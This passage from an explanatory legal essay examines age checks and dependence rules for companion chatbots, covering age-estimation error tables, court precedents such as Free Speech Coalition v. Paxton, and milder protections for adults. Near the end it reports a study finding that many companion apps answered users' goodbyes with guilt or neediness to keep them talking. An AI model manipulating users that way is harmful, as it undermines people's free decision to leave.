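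An average error of three years matters far more for a 19-year-old than for a 40-year-old. Suppose a system's estimates are right on average and its errors follow a bell curve with an average size of 3.1 years. The table gives the results for 1,000 people of each age. With a cut-off of 18, the company lets in anyone whose estimated age is at least 18. With a cut-off of 25, it asks for identification from anyone whose estimated age is under 25.

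| True age | Let in with a cut-off of 18 | Stopped with a cut-off of 18 | Let in with a cut-off of 25 | Stopped with a cut-off of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 303 | 697 | 10 | 990 |
| 19 | 602 | 398 | 61 | 939 |
| 21 | 780 | 220 | 152 | 848 |
| 30 | 999 | 1 | 901 | 99 |

With the lower cut-off, the system lets in three in ten 16-year-olds and stops four in ten 19-year-olds. Raising the cut-off keeps out nearly all 16-year-olds, but almost every 19-year-old then has to show identification. Better systems would make fewer mistakes, but people close to 18 will always be the hardest to judge.

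The effect of mistaking an adult for a minor depends on whether they can prove their age and which law applies. A 19-year-old with a driving licence can correct the mistake in a few minutes. One with no identification could lose access to the product altogether under the GUARD Act, but would still have a restricted version under New York's law.

### Adults who must prove their age

Age checks burden adults, whom the law is not trying to exclude. Some people have no suitable identification. Others will not discuss an illness or their sexuality with a chatbot if the company knows their name. Identification can also leak. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers might have obtained the ID photos of about 70,000 users, some of whom had supplied them to prove their age. Alex Padilla, a Democratic senator from California, voted for the GUARD Act but raised concerns about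 the security of this data. The bill would forbid companies to sell or share the data, or to keep it longer than reasonably necessary.

The Supreme Court considered the burden on adults in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025). Texas required websites to check visitors' ages if more than a third of a site's material was sexual and harmful to minors. By six votes to three, the court upheld the law under intermediate scrutiny, the test that the Sixth Circuit had discussed for encryption code. The majority reasoned that a state may keep such material from children and that asking for proof of age is an ordinary way to do so. It concluded that adults' right to see the material did not include a right to avoid proving their age. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, argued for strict scrutiny, which would have required Texas to show that no less restrictive method would work as well.

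Defenders of chatbot laws can cite *Paxton*, but that case concerned sexual material, which the court had long allowed states to keep from children. Most conversations with companion chatbots are about other things. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. It held that children have free speech rights and that a state has no general power to restrict the ideas they encounter. It also found that the studies linking games to aggression showed at most a correlation, a criticism that also applies to much of the evidence on chatbots.

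An age check for sexual role play should therefore be fairly safe in court, but an age check for every companion chatbot is more doubtful. A state could defend the broader check by arguing that it regulates a product that imitates a relationship, regardless of the ideas the product expresses. That argument remains open because the Florida judge in Garcia's case was not ready to treat a chatbot's output as speech. An age check also differs from the prior restraint in the encryption cases because no official decides what anyone may say.

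### Adults who depend on a chatbot

Some adults also become attached to chatbots. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 per cent of its weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. It had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was over 1.2 million people. The case for protecting 17-year-olds from companion chatbots may seem to apply to lonely adults as well.

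But the argument from capacity does not apply to adults. The law presumes that adults can make their own decisions, and a court removes that power only after assessing the individual. An adult can cancel a contract made while seriously mentally ill or under undue influence, but must prove the illness or influence. Minority also applies to everyone and ends on a known date, whereas a label such as "dependent" has no fixed end, and someone else would decide whom it fits.

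Companies would also struggle to identify dependent users. Suppose 1,500 in every million users are dependent, and a test detects 90 per cent of them but wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else. For every million users, it would flag 1,350 dependent users and 49,925 others, so about 97 per cent of those who lost access would lose it by mistake. A rule based on a diagnosis would avoid some of these errors, but companies would have to collect medical information and might break disability discrimination law.

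Losing access might not help even the people whom the test identified correctly. In 2025 Fang and colleagues followed 981 adults who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Heavier users were lonelier and more dependent at the end. However, the researchers randomly assigned the type of conversation and not the amount of use, so lonely people may have talked to it more.

Milder measures can protect adults without excluding them. Since November 2025, New York has required AI companions to tell users of all ages at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human, according to The Indian Express' *How New York’s proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children*. People who want stronger limits could decide when they need them and set their own, as gamblers do when they ask betting companies to refuse their bets.

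The state can also forbid manipulation. De Freitas and colleagues found that when users said goodbye to popular companion apps in 2025, roughly four in ten replies used guilt, neediness or a similar tactic to keep them talking. A rule against such replies would protect an adult's decision to leave. If an adult knows that the companion is a program, can leave without pressure and still wants to stay, the state should not stop the company from selling it to them.
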